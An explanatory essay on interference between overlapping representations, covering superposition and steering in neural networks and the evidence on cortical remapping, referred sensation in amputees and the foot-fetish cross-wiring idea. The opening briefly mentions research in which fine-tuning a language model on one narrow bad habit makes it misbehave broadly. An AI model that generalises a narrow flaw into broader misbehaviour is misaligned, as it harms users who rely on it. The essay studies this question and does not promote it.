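# When neighbouring features interfere: shared representation as a source of unintended associations in brains and neural networks

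## What does it mean for two features to be neighbours?

Brains and artificial neural networks use the same neurons to represent many things, so activity or training that concerns one thing can change how the network registers another. Researchers call this interference. Neuroscientists have asked whether closeness in the brain explains why some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek in the missing fingers. In machine learning, researchers have asked whether closeness inside a language model explains why training it on one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave in general. The answers depend on what "close" means. The word has at least three meanings in this research, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

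### Neurons, features and directions

A neuron in the brain is a cell that sends electrical pulses. In an artificial network, it is a unit that takes in many numbers and puts out one, called its activation. For language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the units in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that works on one word at a time. A layer with 4,000 such units produces a list of 4,000 activations for each word of a text, and we can treat that list as a point in 4,000-dimensional space.

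A feature is a property of the input or of behaviour that a network represents, such as "touch on the thumb", "written in French" or "insecure code". Researchers don't all agree on a definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without fully committing to any.

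Most researchers picture a feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations. If "French" has a direction, a French sentence moves the activations along it, and later layers detect the language from how far they have moved. When several features are present at once, their vectors add. Researchers usually measure how close two directions are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways.

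Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. If they add a "negative sentiment" direction, for instance, a model asked about a weekly trip to the corner shop complains about it. The effect ends when they stop adding the direction. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand customer-service dialogues. Its effects last longer because it changes the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units.

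Steering has also produced evidence against this picture. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. Neither result fits the view that a vector's direction represents a feature and its length represents the amount of that feature. Because Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, the results show that such directions exist but not how common they are. Still, the angle between two directions can help predict what a model will do but does not guarantee it.

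A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition, and it can be worthwhile when few features are active at once. It is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows that one such neuron in an image classifier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Neuroscientists call the same property in the brain mixed selectivity.

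To separate such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs the activations using only a few features at a time from a long list of candidates. If this works, "dog nose" and "metal pole" become separate entries in the list. But the entries are estimates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

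### Three kinds of closeness

In the brain, two features can be neighbours because the patches of cortex that represent them lie side by side. Primary somatosensory cortex (S1), the strip that first processes touch, holds an ordered map of the body in which the thumb's patch borders the index finger's, with distances measured in millimetres. Activity in one patch can excite or damp activity in the other through lateral connections, nerve fibres that run sideways through the cortex. The order of neurons in a language model's layer has no such significance, so neuron 12 is no more related to neuron 13 than to neuron 3,000. Findings about the body map therefore need a separate argument before they can be applied to artificial networks.

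Two features can also share a neuron, wherever it sits, and can then affect each other through that neuron's output weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe how a neuron in a language model adds a vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along. The vector is the same whatever made the neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they show a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Fine-tuning that changed this neuron's output on hacking texts would presumably also change it on biblical ones.

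Finally, two feature directions can lie at a small angle to each other. Their readouts then overlap, so a later layer that measures how far the activations lie along one direction also picks up part of the signal along the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, describes the same effect in terms of the weights between features. When features overlap, some of the effective weights between them serve no purpose. These "interference weights" carry signals, but they make the model's predictions worse, or at best no better.

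It is easy to run shared neurons and small angles together, and Shi and colleagues separate them with a rotation. Take a layer with two neurons and two features. The network writes the first feature by turning both neurons up equally, and the second by turning the first neuron up and the second neuron down by the same amount. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both look polysemantic. Yet the two directions are at right angles, each readout is perfect, and there is no superposition at all. Trouble comes only when something happens to a neuron. Silence the second one, present the first feature alone at strength 1, and the readings are 0.5 for the feature that is there and 0.5 for the one that is not. (The reverse case cannot arise: two directions with a cosine other than zero always have at least one neuron in common.)

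Researchers disagree about how much unrelated features share neurons in current language models. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in the model they studied have one main role, though some are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to be packed heavily in the residual stream but only lightly in the neurons. If that is right, small angles matter more in these models than shared neurons do. Shone and Dunlap's own figure is consistent with this, since they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure doesn't count cases like the John neuron, which contributes to its two facts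 on different occasions. A lasting change to that neuron's output would still affect both facts.

### Three features in a plane

The simplest case of overlapping directions fits on a sheet of paper. A layer has two dimensions and must hold three features. The most even arrangement sets the directions 120 degrees apart, and Elhage and colleagues found this triangle among the shapes that their small networks learned. If every direction has length 1, the reading of feature *i* is

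$$r_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos\theta_{ij}\, f_j$$

where *f* is the true value of a feature and *θ* the angle between two directions. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

If the first feature is on at strength 1 and the others are off, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The correct readings are 1, 0 and 0. Many networks then apply a threshold called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This corrects the readings, and Shi and colleagues point out that it works at any strength.

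The threshold hides the overlap but does not remove it. When two features are on, each reduces the other's readout by half, so both read 0.5. When all three are on at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

If two features are 60 degrees apart, the cosine between their directions is +0.5, so switching on the first alone gives a reading of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The ReLU lets positive numbers through, so later layers receive a signal that the second feature is half present, even though it is absent.

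A network can reduce this interference by raising the threshold. Elhage and colleagues saw their networks do this with a slight negative bias, which subtracts a constant from each reading, and with longer feature directions to make up for the loss. For the 60-degree pair, it is enough to lengthen both directions by a factor of √2, which doubles every reading, and then subtract 1. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are then 1 and 0. However, a feature that is present at half strength also reads 0. The correction also works only for the range of strengths the network was trained on. If someone steering the model pushes the first feature to strength 3, the readings are 5 and 2. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that steering towards one concept often shifts others by accident, and this example shows one way that could happen.

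The harm an overlap does depends on more than the angle between the features. For simple on-or-off features, *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes multiplying the cosine similarity by the probability that both features are active at the same time (co-activation). Two features that never occur together therefore score zero at any angle. This makes sense if the concern is that two active features distort each other, but the measure leaves out the false 0.5 above, which arises when the second feature is absent.

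### Accidental and related neighbours

Two features in a plane can be at right angles, without overlapping. If a trained network places them 60 degrees apart anyway, there should be a reason, and what the overlap means depends greatly on that reason.

Accidental neighbours are features that are close only because space is short or because of random initial values. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

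Related neighbours are close because they share meaning or often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of the words in stretches of Wikipedia text. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" ended up near each other, and activity on "December" helped the network to rebuild "Christmas". A reading of +0.5, which would be noise between accidental neighbours, is a reasonable guess here because a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Related neighbours still produce mistakes, but understandable ones. When Black and colleagues scaled up a classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah.

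The two are harder to tell apart than to define. In the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are responding to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

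Training the same network twice is a rough test of whether an overlap is accidental. When Olah and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starts, the useful weights agreed and the interference weights were independent of each other, as expected if they were accidental. But Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that odd-looking overlaps in larger language models carry over between architectures and training regimes, which would not happen by pure chance. Some pairs that look accidental may be related in the data in a way nobody has noticed, so calling an overlap accidental is always somewhat provisional.

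The errors in the plane are not learning, because the false 0.5 disappears when the first feature is switched off. An association has to outlast the activity, which requires connections to change so that the first feature later evokes the second more strongly than before. A learning rule that strengthens whatever is active might strengthen the false reading along with the true one. This would be spillover, the strengthening of an untrained feature because it overlaps with a trained one. But training also pushes against errors that reduce accuracy, so it might just as well remove the false reading. This leaves open when a passing error becomes a lasting association, and how anyone would distinguish the result from ordinary generalisation. A child who is bitten by a terrier and comes to fear spaniels has generalised from one dog to another. If the child came to fear metal poles because poles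 and dog noses happened to share neurons, neither meaning nor experience could explain the fear.

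## Is a touch on the face felt in a missing hand because the two are neighbours in the cortex?

Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek in the missing fingers as well as on the cheek. Researchers call this a referred sensation, and it is the best-known proposed example of closeness in the brain creating a false association. The usual explanation is that the face and hand areas are close together in the body map in primary somatosensory cortex (S1), and signals from the face spread into the hand area when it loses its normal input after an amputation. The rest of the brain still processes activity there as a touch on the hand, so the person feels one. Cheeks and fingers have little in common, so on this account the mistake comes from the layout of the map alone.

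The evidence for this explanation looked strong in the 1990s. Much of it looks weaker now, though researchers still disagree about how much of the explanation to abandon.

### From monkeys to phantom hands

In 1984, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated one or two fingers from adult monkeys and, two to eight months later, mapped the hand area of S1 with fine electrodes. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization and the parallel development of CI therapy* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014) reports that most of the area that had responded to the missing fingers now responded to the remaining ones. The change extended about 2 mm past the old borders, and Merzenich's group thought this was the limit.

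In 1991, Pons and colleagues found a much larger change in monkeys whose sensory nerve roots Taub's laboratory had cut twelve years earlier. The cuts stopped touch signals from the fingers, palm, arm and neck from reaching the brain. When the researchers touched the monkeys' faces, neurons responded across the entire former arm area, a distance of 10 to 14 mm.

This led Ramachandran, Rogers-Ramachandran and Stewart (1992), in *Perceptual correlates of massive cortical reorganization*, to ask whether a person with such a brain would feel a touch on the face in the missing arm. Ramachandran found amputees who did. In some, each point on the face matched a particular point on the phantom hand, and neighbouring points on the face matched neighbouring fingers. One felt water running down the face as water running along the phantom limb. People who were merely confused about where a touch came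 from would be unlikely to produce such an orderly map. MIT Technology Review likened the proposed mechanism to a crowded bar, where the people standing nearest an empty stool are the most likely to get it.

In 1995, Herta Flor, Taub and colleagues linked changes in the cortex to phantom pain, which most amputees feel at some time and which is hard to treat. In 13 arm amputees, the researchers estimated how far the face's responses had moved towards the hand area and compared this with the severity of each person's phantom pain. The correlation was 0.93, so one measure accounted for about 85% of the variation in the other. This suggests a strong relationship, even allowing for the small sample.

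The same experiment gave less support to Ramachandran's idea. Touching the face produced a sensation in the phantom limb in only 4 of the 13 people. In three of those four, the sensation was unrelated to the amount of remapping, and only one person had a precise match between points on the face and points on the phantom. Flor's results therefore linked remapping to pain but not to referred touch, although later accounts often treat the two as one finding.

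### Does the face move into the hand area?

The cortex is folded, so two points far apart along its surface can be close together in a straight line. Earlier studies often measured the straight-line distance. In *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) instead unfolded each person's cortex on a computer and measured along the surface. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 17 arm amputees and 21 people with both arms while they moved their lips, hands, arms and feet.

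The lips' patch had moved towards the hand area in the amputees, by an average of 7.8 mm compared with the other side of the brain. But in the comparison group the hand area was about 63 mm from the lips' patch, so the patch had moved only about an eighth of the way. It had moved towards the hand area in 12 of the 17 amputees and away from it in the other five, and the shifts varied widely, from 33 mm towards the hand area to 20 mm away. None of the measures of phantom pain predicted the size of the shift.

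The choice of the lips was also a problem. In monkeys the face is upside down on the map, with the chin and lips next to the hand, and many researchers assumed the same was true of humans. Root, Muret and colleagues (2022), in *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex following congenital but not acquired hand loss*, asked people to move the forehead, nose, lips and tongue in a scanner. The forehead was the hand's nearest neighbour, with the nose, lips and tongue progressively further away. If the nearest neighbour expands into a silent hand area, the forehead should do so before the lips.

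In the cortex of the 17 amputees whom Root and colleagues scanned, the forehead took up, if anything, slightly less of the missing hand's area than it did in people with two hands. The lips were in their usual place, though the evidence on how much of the hand area they covered was inconclusive. Changes were clearer in the 21 participants born with one hand, whose lips and tongue had shifted towards the unused hand area while the forehead had shifted away from it. Distance on the cortical map cannot explain that pattern. The reason may be that people born with one hand use their mouths for jobs that others do by hand, but Root and colleagues note that this idea is still untested.

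Comparing amputees with other people cannot show what any one amputee's brain was like before the operation. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues therefore scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm for medical reasons, and again three and six months afterwards. They followed one to 18 months and another to five years. They also scanned 16 people with both arms over a similar six-month period.

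Participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation, they tried to tap the missing fingers, which all three could still feel. The muscles in the stump contracted, and the cortex responded to attempted movements but not to imagined ones, which shows that the participants were doing more than imagining the taps.

A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and each finger produces its own pattern of activity across them. Schone and colleagues compared each finger's pattern before the amputation with its pattern six months after. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91, where 1 means identical patterns, and fell within the range for people who had not had an amputation. The researchers also used the scans from before surgery to train a program to recognise which finger a participant was moving, then tested it on the phantom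 fingers. It was right 90% of the time for one participant at 18 months, 67% for another at five years and 89% for the third at six months, all well above chance. The participant with the lowest score already had poor control of the fingers before losing them.

To see whether the lips had moved, the researchers cut the S1 strip into 49 numbered segments and worked out the lips' centre of gravity:

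$$\text{centre of gravity} = \frac{\sum_i i\,\beta_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}$$

Here *β* is the activity in segment *i* when the person moves the lips. This average may change little when a faint response appears far from the main one. If all the activity is in segment 10, at strength 10, the centre is 10. Adding a response of strength 1 in segment 30 moves it only to about 11.8. Schone and colleagues therefore also measured the lips' activity inside the hand area directly. Neither measure differed reliably from its value in people with both arms. A further 26 amputees, who had lost a limb 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps, so there was no sign that lip activity gradually spreads into the hand area over decades.

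These results still come from only three people. The comparison group had no scans beyond six months, which makes the later results harder to judge. Two participants also had less distinct finger patterns at their last scan than at their first, though the long gap between scans could explain this. The study is strong evidence that the map's layout survives, but weaker evidence that every detail does.

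### How a map can change when the responses do not

If the human map is so stable, what did Merzenich see in the monkeys? In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that the answer lies partly in how researchers draw maps. They touch several body parts, record how strongly each patch of cortex responds and label the patch with whichever body part produced the strongest response.

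Suppose that a patch of cortex responds at strength 10 to the index finger, 4 to the middle finger and 1 to the lips. A map that labels each patch by its strongest response will label this one "index finger". If the index finger is amputated, the strongest remaining response is the 4 to the middle finger, so a new map will label the patch "middle finger". The response to the middle finger hasn't changed, even though the new label makes it look as if the middle finger has taken over the patch. The overlap was there before the amputation, just as the features 60 degrees apart in the previous section always gave each other a false reading of one half.

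An experiment in people shows that this can happen with real data. Researchers numbed the index finger with an injection and mapped the other four fingers, and the thumb and middle finger appeared to spread into the index finger's area. The researchers then made a map from scans taken before the injection, leaving out the index finger, and it was statistically identical to the map of the numbed hand. All of the apparent takeover came from leaving the index finger out of the comparison. The numbness lasted only a short time, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over months.

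Makin and Krakauer accept that some remapping is real. When researchers cut the nerve that serves the palm side of a monkey's thumb and first two fingers, much of the cortex that had lost its input began to respond to touch on the back of the hand. Most of this change appeared at once, too quickly for new nerve fibres to have grown, so existing connections that had been too weak to notice must have become effective. At first the cortex responded to large, overlapping areas of skin, but over the following weeks and months these areas became smaller and settled into the usual order.

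Makin and Krakauer attribute such changes to existing inputs growing stronger. Cells that have lost their main input may become more sensitive to their remaining inputs, and connections between cells that are active together may strengthen. The two researchers cite an example from mice, in which each whisker has its own small area of cortex. After a stroke destroyed one whisker's area, some cells in the surrounding areas responded more to that whisker when the experimenters plucked the others, forcing the mouse to rely on it. These cells had responded to it from the start, and the other cells did not switch to it.

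The face-to-hand change in monkeys is harder to explain this way, because signals from the two travel to the cortex along separate routes and very few nerve fibres cross the border between their patches. Later experiments suggest that the face's signals join the hand's route lower down, in the brainstem. The hand area stopped responding to the face when researchers switched off the brainstem nucleus that normally relays touch from the hand, but it kept responding when they switched off the face's own patch of cortex. So even in the animals that inspired the theory, the face's signals do not reach the hand area by spreading sideways from the neighbouring patch. If closeness matters in these animals, it is probably closeness in the brainstem.

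The response is also weak. In *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, a joint review by leading researchers from the two sides of the debate, Makin and Flor (2020) point out that touching a monkey's face produces much less activity in the hand area than in the area that normally serves the face.

Part of the explanation for referred touch holds up. If a touch on the face did activate the hand area, the person might well feel it in the hand. Makin and Krakauer describe a patient with paralysed limbs whose S1 hand area researchers stimulated through tiny electrodes. The patient felt touches on the hand and nowhere else, even though the hand had no feeling. Evidently the rest of the brain still interpreted activity in that area as touch on the hand. But there is no good evidence that, in human amputees, touching the face activates the hand area strongly enough to matter.

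### Objections to the stable map

*Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025), a report on Schone's results, includes several objections from the neuroscientist Ben Godde. One is that the participants moved, or tried to move, parts of their bodies, whereas Merzenich and Pons touched their animals. Trying to move a phantom finger sends signals from the brain's movement areas into S1, which might keep the old hand map active even if the map for touch had changed. Godde also pointed out that the participants' arms were already damaged before the first scan, so some reorganisation might have happened by then.

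Makin replied that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, and the lips' map had not moved. This is a good answer for the lips, which were supposed to invade the hand's area, but a weaker one for the hand, because nobody can touch a missing finger to check whether its touch map has survived. As for earlier damage, Schone and colleagues found that activity for the affected hand was normal before surgery, though the program had more trouble telling the fingers apart in one of the three patients. Makin agreed that the study cannot rule out other changes in how the cortex represents the body.

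Another disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reorganisation". Makin and Krakauer reserve the word for cases in which an area gains a new input and performs a new computation that affects behaviour. Godde thinks that making weak connections effective also counts, since it changes how neurons respond. The choice of word makes little difference to the question of false associations, because a strengthened overlap could make someone feel a touch in the wrong place whether or not the connection was new.

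Losing a limb also differs from what happened to Pons's monkeys, whose nerve roots were cut. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the neurophysiologist Juan de los Reyes Aguilar noted that amputation leaves the sensory nerve cells alive, so they can still send signals to the cortex. Surgeons may even attach the cut nerves to other muscles, as they did for one of Schone's three participants. After a spinal injury, the signals may stop altogether, and de los Reyes Aguilar expects more reorganisation in such cases. The monkeys' injury was closer to a spinal injury than to an amputation.

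But even a severe loss of input may leave much of the map in place. In *Characterizing Evoked Movement Patterns and Connectivity in Sensorimotor Cortex After Sensory Loss in Squirrel Monkeys*, Qi, Liao and colleagues (2025) damaged the spinal pathway that carries touch from the hand and examined the animals at least a year later. Electrical stimulation of S1 still produced movements in much the usual arrangement, and the connections between areas looked largely normal, apart from some sparse, widely scattered links between S1 and the motor cortex. Because the experiment mapped movements evoked by stimulation, it does not show whether touching the face would have activated the hand area.

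Makin co-authored the 2015 lip study, Root's and Schone's scans, and the largest controlled test of referred touch, described below. Flor and Taub likewise produced much of the evidence for the older view. Replications by other groups would make both bodies of work easier to trust.

### Phantom pain

Makin and Flor report that several later studies, using different methods and participants, also found Flor's correlation between remapping and pain. In unpublished data Flor collected from ten amputees with phantom pain, the pain tended to be worse the closer the lips were mapped to the thumb, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and pain. Makin's 2015 study of 17 amputees found no such relationship. The studies differed in whether participants moved their lips or felt a touch on them, in how the researchers measured distance and in how they scored pain. Any of these differences could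 have affected the results.

The most interesting evidence for a link between remapping and phantom pain is a nerve-block experiment by Birbaumer and colleagues. They numbed the nerves of the stump in six amputees with phantom pain. In three of them, the pain and the remapping in S1 almost disappeared. The other three kept both. Four amputees without pain had the same injection, and their maps did not change.

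Taub and colleagues conclude that remapping and pain are functionally connected, but accept that the direction of causation is unknown. The altered map might cause the pain, the pain might alter the map, or signals from the stump might maintain both. A map that returns to normal while an anaesthetic is working changes too quickly to depend entirely on newly grown connections, so the result fits quite well with Makin and Krakauer's account of weak inputs becoming stronger.

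Phantom pain is also associated with signs that the hand's map has survived. Makin and Flor describe studies in which amputees with more chronic pain showed more activity in the missing hand's area when they moved the phantom hand. Treatment studies have not resolved the question either, because the brain and the pain changed together and the studies could not show which change led to the other. In one, patients had several sessions of mirror therapy, in which they watched the reflection of the intact hand as if it were the missing one. The lips' map shifted back towards normal in those whose pain improved. In another, patients whose pain fell after weak electrical stimulation of the brain showed less activity for the phantom hand.

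Schone's three participants further complicate the older theory. De los Reyes Aguilar observed that in two of them the pain stayed the same or grew worse after surgery, and changed from burning to cold pricks and itching. Their lip maps did not move into the hand area. So pain in a missing limb can persist and change without the face taking over the hand area, at least on the scale that a scanner can detect.

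Some researchers still prefer the older account. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance and reduces phantom limb pain* (2026) describes two amputees who had magnetic brain stimulation. Their pain eased as the enlarged motor map of the remaining part of the limb returned towards normal, which the researchers consider consistent with harmful plasticity. The study had only two participants and did not map S1, so it provides little evidence about faces and hands.

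### Who feels the touch in the missing hand?

Amputees might feel facial touch in the phantom hand for some other reason, even if the face does not spread into the hand area of the cortex. They commonly feel a touch on the stump as if it were on the missing hand, probably because the cut nerves have grown into the skin there. *Somatosensory Misalignment* (2026) describes something similar after surgeons joined nerves from between the ribs to a nerve of the arm. Referred sensation was absent for the first five and a half months, but was present after 2.3 years and persisted. In these cases the signals arrive along a nerve that used to serve a different part of the body, so the mistake does not require neighbouring patches of cortex to mix.

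For the face, no such rerouting is known, and later studies have rarely found the orderly maps that impressed Ramachandran. Knecht and colleagues found none in the eight amputees they tested. Touching the face sometimes produced a feeling in the phantom, but its location was imprecise and changed between sessions. Touching the opposite side of the face or chest produced a feeling in the phantom almost as often. The neighbour theory has trouble explaining this, because the cortical patches for the opposite side do not border the missing hand's. Taub and colleagues reported that under 7% of amputees had a precise face map. Ramachandran also found fewer in later work, perhaps because doctors who knew of the research had sent the most striking patients first.

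Looser kinds of referral seem much more common. Collins, McKean and colleagues (2017), in *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, brushed a cotton bud over the faces of 19 people with a missing arm or hand and asked where they felt it. Eight (42%) reported feeling it in the phantom limb. Touching the cheek produced the most reports of phantom sensation, while three people reported it from the forehead and two from the chin. If Root and colleagues are right about the human map, the forehead should have produced the most.

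Collins and colleagues took these reports as evidence that the cortex had remapped, but they did not scan anyone's brain. They also did not brush the faces of people with two hands, so we cannot tell how many such people would have reported something similar. One of the eight had been born without the limb but still felt the brush in the palm of the missing hand.

The researchers then asked the eight participants to touch their own faces, and six no longer felt anything in the phantom. The earlier reports may have been partly due to the presence of an experimenter who clearly expected an answer. But people generally feel their own touch less strongly than someone else's, so a weak but real sensation might also have disappeared.

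Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023), in *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, aimed to measure the effect of expectation. They tested 18 amputees, 19 people born with one hand and 22 people with two hands. Computer-controlled motors taped to ten places on the body, five of them on the face, vibrated for half a second at a time while the experimenter was out of the room. After each vibration, participants said whether they had felt one sensation or more than one. If they had felt more than one, they also said which hand they had felt the other in.

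The researchers also falsely told the participants that some of the vibrations would stimulate a newly discovered type of nerve fibre and could cause a second sensation, most often in the hands. They said that a red circle on the screen meant this was likely and a grey one meant it was unlikely, but the colour was unrelated to the vibration that followed.

All three groups reported referred sensations, amputees no more than the others. The red circle produced somewhat more reports than the grey one. About a third of the participants never reported any. Amputees referred sensations to the intact hand as well as the phantom, with no significant difference between the two, and places all over the body could trigger them. People born with one hand also reported sensations in their missing hand. Amoruso and colleagues think this suggests compliance, since these participants had no earlier feeling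 in that hand that a touch could revive.

The experiment shows that suggestion can produce reports like those in the classic studies, but not that it produced all of them. Because everyone heard the same story about special nerve fibres, false reports could have hidden a smaller number of real ones among the amputees. The results for the face leave some room for this, since amputees reported face-evoked sensations slightly more often in the phantom hand than in the intact one, and the other groups showed no such tendency. However, that difference just missed statistical significance, only ten amputees contributed to the comparison, and the difference between groups was not significant either.

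Amoruso and colleagues acknowledge possibilities they cannot rule out. One amputee had the classic pattern, in which touches on the face often produced sensations in the phantom hand. Another felt sensations referred from the neck in daily life. The researchers stimulated only ten places, so they may have missed small areas of skin that would have produced referred sensations. They also cannot tell whether participants actually felt the sensations they reported.

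The researchers did look at the brain of the amputee with the classic pattern of referred sensations. If the face and the phantom hand had come to share cortex, moving the face and moving the phantom thumb should have produced unusually similar patterns of activity in the missing hand's area. The activity patterns were not unusually similar in this person or in the amputees as a group. But referred sensations usually come from touch, and nobody touched the participants' faces in the scanner.

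An earlier study by Flor and colleagues did scan amputees while they were feeling referred sensations. Activity rose in S1 and in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps track the position of body parts, and fell in the secondary somatosensory cortex, another touch area. S1 may therefore be involved when a touch is felt in a missing hand. But the mistake could arise in any of several areas, and the rise in S1 does not show that the face's signals came from the neighbouring patch of cortex.

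## Does the foot's place beside the genitals on the body map explain foot fetishism?

On the standard map of S1, the foot lies next to the genitals. If signals from neighbouring patches invade a patch that has lost its input, people who have lost a leg should sometimes feel genital touch in the missing foot. Ramachandran and Hirstein (1998) predicted this in *The perception of phantom limbs*, and also predicted that these people would rarely feel a touch on the face in the missing foot.

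Two of their patients reported sensations in the phantom foot during sex. One, a 60-year-old engineer, felt erotic sensations there and described an orgasm "much bigger than it used to be". *Phantom lower limb as a perceptual marker of neural plasticity* (Aglioti, Bonazzi and Cortese, 1994) had already reported similar sensations in three leg amputees. Touching the skin near the stump produced sensations at particular points on the phantom leg, while stimulation of the genitals during sex, or of the anus during defecation, produced less precise ones. As with hands and faces, suggestion could account for some of these reports.

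Ramachandran and Hirstein then wondered, in one bracketed sentence, whether foot fetishes in people with both legs might come from the same kind of accidental "cross wiring". They claimed only that this was more plausible than Freud's view that feet attract people because they resemble penises. According to Live Science's *Why Do People Have Foot Fetishes?*, Ramachandran later said he had solved the mystery. The same article cites research on fetish discussion groups in which nearly half of all fetishes for non-genital body parts concerned feet, so the prevalence of foot fetishes does need explaining.

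But amputees are a poor guide to everyone else, because in a person with two feet the foot's patch on the map still gets its normal input. The direction is also wrong, because the engineer felt genital stimulation in the foot, whereas a fetish requires feet to produce sexual feelings.

### Are the foot and the genitals really neighbours?

The standard map comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the exposed cortex of about 400 awake patients and asked what they felt. Only three reported a genital sensation. Cazala, Vienney and Stoléru (2015), in *The cortical sensory representation of genitalia in women and men*, point out that none of these sensations came from the inner wall of the cortex, where it folds down between the two halves of the brain. Yet Penfield's drawing of the map, the homunculus, puts the genitals on that wall, below the toes. Scientific American's *Where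 Are Genitals Represented in the Brain?* notes that only nine of the patients were women. Penfield suspected that modesty had kept some patients quiet, and admitted in 1937 that there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

Later studies disagree, largely according to their method. Cazala and colleagues reviewed 23 of them. Those that recorded electrical or magnetic signals through the scalp mostly placed the response on the inner wall, but these methods locate activity poorly, and some of the researchers had assumed where the signals came from. Most brain scans showed activity on the upper outer surface. In 2005, for example, Kell and colleagues brushed the penises of eight men with a toothbrush and found a response on the outer surface, between the areas for the foot and the torso. Knop, Spengler and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Tactile Functional Mapping and Use-Associated Structural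 Variation*, used a small air-driven membrane to stimulate the clitoral area of 20 women. They also found responses on the outer surface, near the areas for the hip and knee, though the exact spot varied from woman to woman.

Proelss, Tuncer and colleagues (2025), in *Males but not females report genital sensations evoked by fixed-parameter stimulation*, used Penfield's method, stimulating the cortex of eight awake patients during tumour surgery. All three men felt genital sensations when the electrode was beside the area for the upper leg. None of the five women did. At the spots where Knop's participants had responded, the women often felt something in the leg instead. The women's genital area may need a stronger current to produce sensations. The surgeons concentrated on the outer surface, so the experiment doesn't rule out a second genital area on the inner wall.

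The psychologist Barry Komisaruk thinks the genitals are mapped on the inner wall, and the outer response comes from the groin, which other researchers' devices stimulate by accident. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both Knop's and Proelss's studies, told Scientific American that Komisaruk's participants touched themselves, so the activity on the inner wall came from planning the movement. Cazala and colleagues tentatively suggest that both locations are real. The outer one might register touch on the skin and the inner one the sensation of an erection, although they note that some scans do not fit this explanation. Small samples make the disagreement harder to settle. Scientific American counted 17 studies over 40 years, with about 15 people in each.

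If the outer location is right, the closest neighbours of the genitals are probably the upper leg and lower trunk. This weakens the cross-wiring idea but doesn't rule it out, since the foot isn't very far away. If sexual feeling spreads to whatever is nearest, though, thigh fetishes should be more common than foot fetishes.

### Are feet erogenous?

Turnbull, Lovett and colleagues (2014), in *Reports of intimate touch*, tested the idea by asking 793 people, mostly students from Britain and South Africa, how sexually arousing touch was on each of 41 body parts, on a scale up to 10. The clitoris averaged 9.17 and the penis 9.00. Neuroskeptic (2013), in *The Erogenous Zones of The Brain*, reports that the mouth, nipples, nape of the neck and thighs also scored highly, while feet and toes were among the lowest. The high score for thighs fits the newer map, but thighs are also next to the genitals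 on the body itself, which could explain the score without the map.

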